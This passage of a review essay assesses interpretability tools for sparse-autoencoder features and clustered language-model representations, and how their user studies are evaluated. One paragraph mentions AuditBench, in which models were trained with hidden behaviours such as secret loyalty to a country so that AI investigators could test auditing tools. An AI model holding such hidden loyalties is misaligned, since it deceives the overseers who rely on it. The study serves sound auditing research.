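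Most of the points in the matrix follow the diagonal, but one passage has a high activation and a low similarity. The user opens it and finds that "plant" there means a factory. The user infers that the feature mainly detects the word and also links it to vegetation. Results from new sentences that the user types in, each containing "plant", support this inference.

The user then steers the model as it continues the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Without steering, the model writes about the garden. Raising the feature makes it mention more plants and use more botanical terms, while lowering the feature shifts the text towards the surroundings and the narrator's emotions.

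The factory passage is good evidence that the explanation is incomplete, which a user who read only the explanation would have missed. The evidence that the feature also represents vegetation is weaker. A feature that only promoted the word "plant" would also produce botanical text from this prompt, because "plant" usually means vegetation when the subject is a garden. A prompt about a company would separate the two possibilities better. The user could also have typed a sentence about ferns and roses without the word "plant", but Li and colleagues don't describe such a test.

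Cho and colleagues looked for features that match a single word and its variants, and deleted them one at a time. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the deletions lowered the model's score for the word at every layer, by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If feature 983, in layer 4, is of this type, its direct effect on the output is probably small. But deletions in early layers disturbed the following layers more, so a feature there can still affect later processing.

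People can also mistake a word for an idea when a feature's label is more abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that seems to represent reasoning may only track wording that often accompanies reasoning.

### Superheroes and their neighbours

The second scenario begins with "superhero" and leads to feature 6610 in layer 11, which responds strongly to superheroes' names. When the feature is raised, the model answers the prompt "My favorite hero is" with names such as "Dr. Strange". At lower strengths, it gives more general characters.

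The user then selects "Superman" and "Batman" and asks for other features that are active on those words. Three of these features lie in regions of the map labelled technical, medical and scientific, so the user doubts that they have much to do with superheroes. The user checks one, feature 12945, and finds no common theme in the passages that activate it most strongly. The map saves time here, but it is risky to rely on because a feature with a bad explanation will land in the wrong region, however well it fits the concept.

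Another feature, 9638, lies close to 6610 on the map. It responds to Harry Potter and similar franchises but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concludes that 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises and that 6610 represents heroes in general. The first conclusion follows from a well-chosen test. The second would require 6610 to respond to Hercules and Sun Wukong, but Li and colleagues mention only its response to superheroes.

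### Twelve students try the tool

Li and colleagues recruited 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explaining AI systems. Each session had four phases of 20 minutes. After an introduction and some practice, the participants all did the same guided task of finding the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then chose a subject of their own, such as food or history, and looked for at least one feature they could validate. The last phase was a questionnaire and an interview.

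On a five-point scale, average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "easy to learn" to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The six views averaged between 4.42 and 4.58. With 12 participants, four people changing a rating by one point could close the gap between the highest and lowest averages, so the order of the views means little. Of the 120 ratings, 116 were 4 or 5 and the other four were 3.

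The ratings show that the students liked the tool, but Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose in the guided task, how long they took or whether their interpretations were right. The task would be hard to mark anyway, because Lieberum and colleagues expect that many Gemma Scope features overlap, so several could be reasonable answers for negative emotions. Li and colleagues also didn't compare ConceptViz with Neuronpedia, which already lets people search explanations, test features on their own text and steer with them.

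The interviews reveal more about individual views. One participant valued the passages where activation and similarity diverged, because they exposed faults in the explanations. Another called steering the best-designed part. A third thought steering was promising but needed improvement, because users sometimes had to try several times before they learned anything from it. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that steering requires both the right feature and the right strength.

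The same participant found that the map sometimes failed to separate features that matched the query from those that didn't, and suggested using the query when drawing the map. Others asked for smoother colour changes between clusters, more automatic suggestions of explanations and example sentences, and a Transformer diagram showing where each layer sits. One pointed out that choosing a layer takes some knowledge of what different layers tend to represent.

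*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a later tool that ranks features by how they relate to a text classifier's predictions and mistakes, so it doesn't depend on written explanations. Five PhD students tried it and made some related requests. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which ConceptViz partly supports by finding other features for selected tokens. SAEfarer's users also wanted to read whole texts, because a snippet copied into the test box could give a different activation without its original context. Some thought the SAEs were poor, and one said this would limit the tool.

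Li and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence on the quality of the SAEs and their explanations, and respond that users can check the explanations in the later views. This works for features that the search has found. But if a feature's explanation doesn't mention the concept, the feature may never appear among the matches, and the user then can't correct the explanation.

Li and colleagues also concede that people new to SAEs might struggle more than these participants did, and that guided tasks may not reflect the complexity of real research. The interactive parts stayed responsive with up to a million features, although UMAP becomes slow to compute at larger scales. They have also applied the method to SAEs for GPT models, so it isn't tied to Gemma 2. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page lists a successor collection, Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025. ConceptViz could probably use it with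 little redesign if someone first generates explanations for its features.

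## SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer: maps of thousands of features

ConceptViz takes one query at a time, so it suits people who already know which concept they are looking for. SAE Semantic Explorer (November 2025) and Concept Explorer (March 2026) support browsing. SAE Semantic Explorer loads a list of over a thousand concepts and shows how the matching features are arranged in each layer. Concept Explorer maps every feature in a layer at several levels of detail, from a coarse overview to small neighbourhoods.

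### Starting from a list of concepts

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against drawing every feature at once. The SAEs it uses for Gemma 2 2B have about 65,000 features per layer, four times as many as the SAEs in ConceptViz, and drawing a dot for each would make the dots overlap. Many features are also of low quality or respond to several unrelated things, so a complete map would include many that are hard to interpret.

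The user loads a set of concepts sorted into categories. Yan and colleagues tried two sets. THINGSplus, compiled by people, has 1,448 concepts in 53 categories such as mammals and food. Subjects, compiled with help from a language model, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. For each concept, the tool searches Neuronpedia for features whose written explanations resemble it, and by default keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.5. A bar chart shows how many concepts it found in each layer. Clicking a layer opens a table of categories, a UMAP map and a network of the retrieved features. The user can pin one category to see which others share features with it.

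Every feature on the screen has a familiar name from the list. But, as with probing, a feature can appear only if the list includes a matching concept. For example, neither set is likely to show a feature for the first word of a sentence.

The tool uses the explanations only to retrieve features. It then arranges those features by their directions in the model, whereas ConceptViz arranges features by their explanations.

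### A ball mapper graph on six points

UMAP can separate features that are really neighbours, so the tool adds a network that it builds with an algorithm called ball mapper. Suppose six features lie on a line, with bread at 0, sugar at 2, honey at 3, bee at 4, wasp at 5.5 and laptop at 12. (Real features in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, and the tool uses cosine distance.) With a radius of 2, the algorithm could proceed as follows:

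1. It draws a ball around bread, which takes in everything within 2 units: bread and sugar.
2. Honey is the next feature that no ball covers yet. Its ball contains sugar, honey and bee.
3. Wasp is still uncovered. Its ball contains bee and wasp.
4. Laptop gets a ball to itself.

Each ball becomes a node, and the algorithm joins two nodes if they share a feature:

[bread, sugar] — [sugar, honey, bee] — [bee, wasp]  [laptop]

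Flattening can't create or remove these links, because the algorithm computes them from the full vectors. But the result depends on where the algorithm starts. If it starts with sugar, the first ball holds bread, sugar, honey and bee, and the separate middle node disappears.

It also depends on the radius. The tool estimates the radius from the distances between features, then repeatedly multiplies it by 0.9 until no node has more than five features. If the limit in the example were two, the tool would shrink the radius three times, to about 1.46. Sugar would still share a node with honey, and honey with bee, but bread and wasp would lose their links.

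### Food, animals and foxes in Gemma 2

The UMAP maps for THINGSplus showed a dense cloud in Gemma 2's early layers, two large groups in the middle layers and a more connected arrangement in the deeper layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model starts with general representations, specializes them and later integrates them. The maps for academic subjects changed less from layer to layer.

In the middle layers, the network showed many small groups where the map showed two. Some of these small groups could come from the limit of five features per node. Where features lie close together, the tool shrinks the balls to stay within the limit, and smaller balls share fewer features. Repeating the analysis with several limits would show which groups persist. The layers also aren't directly comparable, because the tool retrieves a different set of features for each one, depending on what the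 features' explanations happen to mention.

Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in layer 0 and clearly separated in layer 25. Other categories bordered each other. In layer 23, for example, one node contained features for sugar, honey and bee, which Yan and colleagues describe as a boundary between food and animals. The node shows that the three feature directions are close, but not why. They could be close because of related meanings, since sugar and honey are both sweet foods, or because the words often appear in the same texts, as honey and bees do.

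A search for "fox" kept returning features whose explanations were about Fox News, but the nearest neighbour in the same node was "wolf", which suggests that the direction relates to the animal. Such a feature may respond to both senses of "fox", even though its explanation mentions only one. A user could check by testing it on a sentence about a fox crossing a road.

Yan and colleagues also traced a path of overlapping nodes between mathematics and computer science. Enough short steps can connect very different things, so the path would mean more if no path of similar length connected mathematics to an unrelated subject.

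Neither this paper nor the one on Concept Explorer reports a user study. The evidence for both tools consists of examples their makers selected.

### Concept Explorer: landmarks and the features below them

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which is meant to let users find a layer's main concepts, its rarest ones and the overlaps between them without thinking of a query. The tool turns each feature's explanation into a vector and arranges the vectors with HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP.

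HUMAP first links each explanation to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength $p_{ij}$. It then simulates random walks along the links. A walk at explanation *i* moves to neighbour *j* with probability

$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_m p_{im}},$$

so if the links from an explanation have strengths 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the walk takes the strongest one half the time. The explanations that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and the landmarks make up the next level of the hierarchy. Repeating the procedure produces coarser and coarser levels.

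Random walks also determine each landmark's region of influence, the set of explanations it represents on the level below. Landmarks with overlapping regions appear close together, and larger circles stand for larger regions. The user moves down a level by selecting one or more landmarks, and the tool draws a new map of their regions. Clicking a feature shows its explanation and the passages that activate it most. The user can also label groups.

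Walks mostly visit well-connected explanations, so unusual ones seldom become landmarks. To find rare concepts, users look for points that are far from any dense group or have small regions. A concept that is rare in this sense has few similar explanations, but its feature could still be active in a large share of all texts.

### Punctuation and symbols in SmolLM2

Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried the tool on layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, using an SAE with 36,864 features. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and collected the 16 passages that activated each feature most. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then used those passages to write an explanation of each feature.

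One large group contains features for punctuation. Feature 12378 responds to marks that end sentences, such as full stops and ellipses, and feature 22970 responds to a wider range of sentence boundaries. A small region inside the group contains features for dashes and list markers.

Another landmark represented 20 features for symbols. Opening it showed three subgroups: one for programming tokens, one for list separators, and one that combined placeholder markers, such as double angle brackets, with Java annotations, such as "@Override".

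The prompt for GPT-5 mini put each activating token between double angle brackets, and some of the explanations treat these brackets as part of the original text. The explanation of feature 9529, for instance, describes interface tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The prompt may therefore have created part of the subgroup, and features could end up side by side only because GPT-5 mini misread their passages in the same way.

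Feature 11714 has a different problem because it may have no single meaning. Its explanation lists file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal" as short labels and identifiers. The map puts the feature with programming and symbols.

### Similar descriptions and similar use

Errors like these matter because a map of explanations places features by how similar their descriptions are, but the model may use those features differently. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that became active together on prompts about countries, translation and verbs. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had an explanation that mentioned Spain, and the explanations for some groups about translation languages referred to programming. A search for "Spain"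 would have missed the Spain groups, and a map of explanations would have put those translation groups in the wrong place.

Liu and Han tested another Gemma 2 feature, which Neuronpedia labelled as encouragement and positive affirmation. Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77.0 when they made the subject male, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who loves cars and football. They concluded that the feature tracks stories about women. But changing the hobbies lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so their label may be incomplete too.

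The alternative is to ignore explanations and group features by when they are active. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of features, they computed the phi coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j\,(N - n_i)(N - n_j)}}.$$

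Here $N$ is the number of blocks, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which each feature is active, and $n_{ij}$ is the number in which both are. With 1,000 blocks, two features that are each active in 900 blocks and share 810 have a phi of 0, because chance alone would produce that overlap. Two features that are each active in 100 blocks and share 50 have a phi of 0.44.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose split into dialogue and short messages, and scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The match was 954 standard deviations above chance on one test and 74 on another, but with 16,000 features even a loose match can be that far from chance, so these figures don't show how well directions predict which features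 occur together.

At a finer scale, the cosine similarity between features' directions may be a poor guide to how related the features are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compared five measures of relatedness on nine features of Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups. This is a problem for SAE Semantic Explorer, which arranges features by that measure, although nine features make a small test.

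Simple co-occurrence has a weakness here as well. Features for Monday and Tuesday belong together but may rarely be active on the same token, while features for unrelated subjects may be active together just because the subjects share texts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics, which gives each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

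where $s_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The numbers $h_i$ absorb how common each feature is. $J_{ij}$ measures the direct tie between two features after accounting for the others, and it is negative if they avoid each other. Grouping features with strong ties of either sign can keep Monday and Tuesday together. This measure separated the nine features well, as did the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Applied without labels, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

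Whether features count as occurring together also depends on the length of text considered. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs in which each feature can carry its activity forward from token to token, at a rate the SAE learns. They joined four sentences on different subjects and examined the slowest 1% of features. Token by token, the average similarity between activations was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 across subjects. Adding up the activity carried forward widened this gap from 0.03 to 0.57. This was a single example, but it suggests that grouping by token and by passage can give quite different maps.

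Co-occurrence can organize texts as well as features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) sorted 30,000 snippets by the sets of features they activate in a small Gemma 3 model, and found groups that people could interpret.

None of these groupings proves that the model uses a group as a unit, and neither Explorer offers a way to test this by intervening on features. Deng and colleagues did so with a question about China's language. They switched off the group of features for China and strengthened the group for Nigeria, and the model's most likely answer became "English". Replacing one country with another this way produced the expected answer in 96% of cases, while replacing one verb with another worked in only 48%.

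### ICA Lens: following a word and a component

In Liu and Han's ICA Lens (June 2026), the user enters a text and the explorer lists the strongest components for each token, with labels and example passages, so it doesn't need a map. The components come from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions in the model's activations along which the values are far from a bell curve, for instance because they are near zero for most tokens and very large for a few. ICA finds at most as many components as the activation vectors have dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small, compared with tens of thousands of features in a typical SAE.

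To follow a word, the user reads down the layers. Here are some of the strongest components for two uses of "bank" in the same paragraph:

| Layer | "Maya stopped at the bank" | "sitting on the grassy bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | Bank or mortgage, room or place | The same |
| 2 | Organization, business | Organization, water |
| 8 | Financial, place or building | Water, follows "on", financial |
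| 10 | Department, investment | Crouching or sitting, body movement |

For the riverside sense of "bank", a water component is among the five strongest in layer 2. A financial component is among the five strongest in layers 6 and 8 but drops out by layer 10. A single cluster label per layer would hide this overlap. Because each layer has its own components, the explorer links similar ones in adjacent layers. Berger's tool can't link its clusters this way.

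The user can also choose one component and follow it through a sentence. In layer 6, component 67 stays near zero throughout "She arrived at the library to study for her exam". In a sentence about Maya's visit to the bank, it rises at "bank" and remains active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so it tracks a financial context rather than a single word. Component 273 responds to "arrived at the library to study" and to Maya stopping at the bank and waiting in line to deposit a check. Liu and Han interpret it as arrival or purpose. Both sentences contain an arrival and a purpose, so separating the two would take a sentence with a purpose but no arrival.

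Liu and Han tested their labels more systematically than either Explorer's developers did. Annotators examined 150 random components from three models and labelled 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. They also wrote matched sentences to test labels. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a similarly built sentence about leaving before dinner. A second expert checked the 127 confident labels with new sentences and found 121 supported and six partly supported. This expert saw each label before writing the sentences, so the check doesn't show whether two people would independently choose the same label.

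## What the user studies show and what they leave untested

Liu and Han had a second expert check their labels against new sentences. Evaluations of the other tools seldom include such a check. They record what people thought of a tool or noticed while using it, but rarely test whether the patterns were real or whether people would have found them anyway by reading a list of sentences.

### The evaluations side by side

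The table below includes one study of a different sort of tool because it is the only study with a comparison group. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, tested a browser tool that lets beginners inspect and alter a model's hidden representations. They compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how the Transformer works.

| Tool | Participants | Task | Measure | Baseline | Result |
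|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | Users of the public release | Their own projects | Uptake, comments | None | About 400 GitHub stars; outside groups adopted it |
| RNNVis | 2 machine learning researchers, 2 graduate students | Guess which of two models is better | Guesses, opinions | None | All 4 guessed right |
| Berger's tool | 3 computer science graduate students | Free exploration | Reported insights, ease of use | None | Found word classes, dates and topics; thought the design complex |
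| LMFingerprints | 2 computational linguists | Free exploration | Comments | None | Patterns for numbers and stopwords |
| LayerFlow | 1 computational linguist, 3 visual analytics specialists | Judge maps of three words; interviews | Comments | None | Valued having several aids; found quality measures hard |
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students | Find a feature for negative emotions, then explore | Ratings out of 5 | None | Averages of 4.33 to 4.67 |
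| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students | Try the tool | Comments | None | Wanted whole texts and all active features |
| PatchLens | 61 non-experts | Guided lessons | 13-question quiz, ratings | Transformer Explainer | 57% correct against 67%; inconclusive |

The papers on LMExplorer, SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer report no user study. Excluding PatchLens and the public release of LSTMVis, the studies in the table had 30 participants in total. At least 22 were students and only three were computational linguists, although most of these tools are meant to reveal patterns in language.

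A developer's case study shows that a tool can reveal a pattern at least once. For example, readers can retrace Berger's steps from nouns to noun-like adjectives. But developers know what every mark means, have a fair idea of what the model has learned, and choose which session to publish, so their case studies don't show how often a session ends without a finding or with a mistaken one.

Interviews are good at finding problems with a design but much worse at estimating how common those problems are. One person interviewed about RNNVis mistook clusters of units for layers, and a single mistake like that is enough to justify a clearer label. But if three people all read a chart correctly, the error rate among similar users could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three people in a row would read it correctly about one time in 20.

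Free exploration is closer to how a researcher would use a tool, and it shows what people notice when nobody tells them where to look. But nobody knows how many patterns there were to find, so the results don't show what the participants missed.

When people rate a tool after a guided task, their opinions are easier to compare because everyone did the same task. But high ratings, such as those for ConceptViz, are weak evidence that a tool leads people to the right feature, since someone who confidently chose the wrong one will also think the tool helped. The user study of ELIA, a newer tool in which one model explains analyses of another, has the same limitation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) acknowledges that the study covered only subjective ratings and short sessions.

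### How often visual insights are false

To measure how often people make mistakes when they explore data visually, researchers need data whose true patterns they already know. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues therefore generated artificial records about shoppers and sleepers for *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018). Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in full.

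The 28 participants were students who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records, using a tool with bar charts, heatmaps, brushing and filtering. The researchers asked them to write down any reliable observations. In the data, the researchers had correlated each attribute with one other, such as age with income, and left all other pairs unrelated.

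The students reported 155 insights. Multiplying the thesis's averages by the number of participants gives these totals:

| Participant's claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

The published paper's main reported result is that over 60% of the insights were false, based on the average of the participants' individual error rates (62.5%). When the insights are pooled, 92 of 155 were false, or 59%. Among claims that a pattern existed, which matter most here, 76% were false.

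The number of comparisons people make partly explains this. Zgraggen used video, eye tracking and interviews to count another 620 comparisons that the students made without reporting anything, about 22 each. If each comparison on noise has a 5% chance of looking like a pattern, ten comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Statistical tests removed most of the errors. When the researchers tested the insights on the same records the students had explored, 11% of the confirmed patterns were still false, because those records contained the quirks that had suggested them. Testing on fresh records, or correcting for all the unreported comparisons as well, reduced the share of false patterns to about 5 or 6%.

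These rates won't carry over directly to Berger's tool. The shopping data had 12 attributes and therefore 66 possible pairs, of which only six were truly related. Someone who named pairs at random would have been wrong 91% of the time. BERT's vectors contain a lot of real structure, so a guess about them is more likely to be right. A book of 100,000 words also has less sampling noise than 300 shoppers, at least for common clusters. But Berger's full grid has 2,500 cells with ten spacings in each, so it displays 25,000 counts. If one in a hundred looks unusual by chance, the grid will show 250 misleading spikes.

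The task and the display also affect the error rate. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odds and Insights* that Zgraggen's participants had no incentive to be cautious and saw no indication of uncertainty. They also cite a study by Battle and Heer, in which people answered focused questions with the charting program Tableau and got at most 25% wrong.

Sarma and colleagues ran an online experiment in which they paid people according to the quality of their decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 stores in one region, and decided which regions were profitable on average. Those who saw only a dot for each store did worse than a procedure that runs an ordinary statistical test on every chart without correcting for the number of charts. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than that procedure, but not as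 well as one with a standard correction. Berger's grid has no similar guide to uncertainty, and marking the count expected by chance in each cell might prevent many false insights.

Smoothing can hide problems too. Correll, Li and colleagues (2023) showed people sets of 20 charts, 19 with ordinary random data and one in which a fifth of the values were identical. People picked out the odd chart 35% of the time with heavily smoothed curves and 85% of the time with faint dots that darkened where they overlapped. Berger's membership charts are smoothed curves, and their data also contain many identical values. For instance, a word that occurs twice can only have a membership of 0, 1/2 or 1. Heavy smoothing may make many such words at 1/2 look like a broad group of context-dependent words.

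### When a pattern depends on the dataset

A pattern that is real in one text can still mislead people about what the model has learned. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by reading the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. They represented each sentence with a 768-number vector, taken from BERT's final layer at a special marker that BERT uses to represent the whole input, and treated each position in the vector as a neuron.

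Researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and often began with a date. In novels, they were about characters pulling out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora results could easily have concluded that the neuron represents songs.

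To see whether this was common, pairs of annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences along a random direction in BERT's space, or randomly drawn sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were randomly drawn.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
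|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| A random draw | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of the random draws, so they weren't just imagining the patterns in the top sentences. But when each judgement is counted separately, annotators saw a pattern in a random draw 19 times out of 58, about a third. That higher rate applies to anyone exploring a tool alone. Dalvi and colleagues' clusters, 87% of which counted as meaningful, would probably have passed a similar control comfortably.

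Random directions did about as well as neurons, so a readable list of top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. They report annotating 25 neurons, but their results list 25 sets of sentences across all four datasets. If they tested each neuron on every dataset, the average comes from only about six neurons.

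They trace these shifting patterns to three causes: each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Because of the first two, the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a subject, and another dataset will have different sentences furthest along the same direction. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

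Some directions did keep a meaning across all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would almost never produce that.

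The study left vectors for individual words to future work, so its result doesn't apply directly to Berger's clusters. K-means groups words whose vectors are close, and words that are close in BERT's space usually share some property, so the greater risk is that a cluster's name is too narrow. A cluster that looks like "church buildings" in Butler's guide might collect schools and offices in another book. A user could check this by keeping the centres from the first book, assigning the second book's words to them, and reading the clusters again. SAE features are more like the neurons in this study, because their explanations also come from the passages that activate them most in one collection of text.

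### The case for small studies

Developers of these tools have good reasons to rely on a handful of participants. Few people know both linguistics and the internals of language models. There is also no complete list of the patterns in BERT's vectors to check discoveries against, and the tool would be unnecessary if there were. A test limited to known patterns would not count unexpected ones, such as the religious and architectural groups that one of Berger's students found.

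Brath and colleagues expect exploration to produce hypotheses for later investigation. A session can therefore be useful even if many of its hypotheses turn out to be wrong, provided someone investigates them.

Feedback from a small group can also change a design in ways that a score would not suggest. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students. The students used a programming notebook to run the logit lens, a technique that translates the hidden representation at each layer into the words closest to it. Ten of the 13 said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, so people outside computer science may also have trouble reading Berger's charts. Several students wanted to change a representation and see the effect, so the researchers designed PatchLens to let users drag a representation from one prompt into another.

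One student in the workshop typed a list of male and female word pairs ending in "pilot:" and found that several middle layers tended towards "steward". The student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the whole model from this. Small studies of these tools are quite good at producing such leads, but most end before anyone follows them up.

### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

No controlled study seems to have tested whether people find true patterns in clustered representations. The PatchLens study comes closest, but it tested what people learned about language models in general. The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, then gave both groups the same quiz.

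The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers out of 13, and the other group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the study doesn't show which tool teaches better. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons didn't cover, and excluding that question shrinks the gap by about a quarter.

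Participants rated their own understanding slightly higher with PatchLens (3.45 out of 5) than with Transformer Explainer (3.30), the reverse of how the two groups scored. This difference is also too small to mean much. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But the ratings alone would not have suggested that the PatchLens group might have learned less.

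Lincroft and colleagues also logged what participants did. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 participants wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. Such logs take little effort to collect, and researchers could use them to check whether users of a tool like Berger's ever open the example sentences before naming a cluster.

Studies of how people read a model's step-by-step reasoning have had clearer results, because the reasoning contains errors that participants can either find or miss. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged the reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time with plain text, 80.6% with interactive text and 85.6% with an interactive graph, so more than half of the gain didn't require a graph. *ReTrace* (2025) found that interactive views of reasoning beat a baseline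 on nearly all its evaluation questions, and on perceived ease and workload. Neither study involved hidden representations, but both compared interactive tools with a baseline, which Berger's study did not.

Other researchers measure whether interpretability tools help an AI investigator. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and gave an AI agent different tools for uncovering them. Some tools that did well on their own failed to improve the agent's results. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and return its answers. A display of clusters could fail in the same way if the person looking at the charts misses a pattern that statistics can easily detect.

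### A stronger test of Berger's views

Berger's tool would suit a controlled test, because every chart comes from counting cluster labels. Researchers could start by planting patterns in a book, each matched to one of the views:

- **Co-occurrence:** They edit several hundred sentences so that a date comes exactly two phrases before a place name, which should produce a spike at spacing 2 in the grid.
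- **Span length:** They give some of the people in the book three-word titles, which should darken a square in the heatmap.
- **Example sentences:** They add many two-word phrases from one cluster, some of them compounds such as "stone chapel" and others accidental neighbours such as "monks bread". The counts look the same for both, so participants have to read the sentences to tell which kind is more common.

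BERT or k-means may not register these edits, so the researchers would first have to confirm that the patterns appear in the cluster labels.

They would then randomly assign participants to different versions of the tool:

| Version | What a lower score than the full tool's would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full tool | – |
| Without the co-occurrence grid | The grid helps people find relationships |
| Without the span heatmap | The heatmap helps people find phrases |
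| Without example sentences | Reading sentences prevents mistakes |
| Plain list of sentences for each cluster | The charts help beyond reading |

In Berger's design, users reach the sentences by clicking on the grid, so the version without a grid would need another way to reach them. Otherwise, the test would remove both the grid and the sentence view.

Participants would explore half of the book's chapters and write each finding as a claim that can be tested by counting, such as "cluster 8 comes directly before cluster 3 more often than chance". The researchers would then assign the words in the other half to the existing cluster centres and repeat the count. If chance predicts 20 such pairs in these held-out chapters, a count of 60 would support the claim but a count of 22 would not. Repeating the count on a second book about a different subject would show whether the claim applies to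 BERT or only to the first book. To test a cluster name such as "adjectives", someone who hasn't seen the charts could judge whether it fits a random sample of held-out words.

This would give each version two scores, the share of planted patterns that participants found and the share of their claims that failed on new text. Both scores are needed because someone who reports every spike will find most of the planted patterns along with many false ones. Participants could be paid for true claims and penalized for false ones, as in Sarma and colleagues' experiment.

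The main obstacle is recruitment. With about 30 people per group, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions, or 17 percentage points. Five groups of that size would need 150 people, far more experts than are likely to volunteer. Linguistics students could take part instead, and fewer would be enough if each used two versions of the tool on two different books. The few available experts could explore the full tool freely, with the same check on held-out text.

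The plain list might work well for naming a cluster. Brath and colleagues note that simple displays such as highlighted text are often better for well-defined goals. The grid is more likely to help with order and spacing, which are hard to keep track of while reading.

However, success with planted patterns may not carry over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this concern about tests on models with planted behaviours, where the results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model. The claims about natural patterns would therefore deserve at least as much weight as those about planted ones when comparing the versions.
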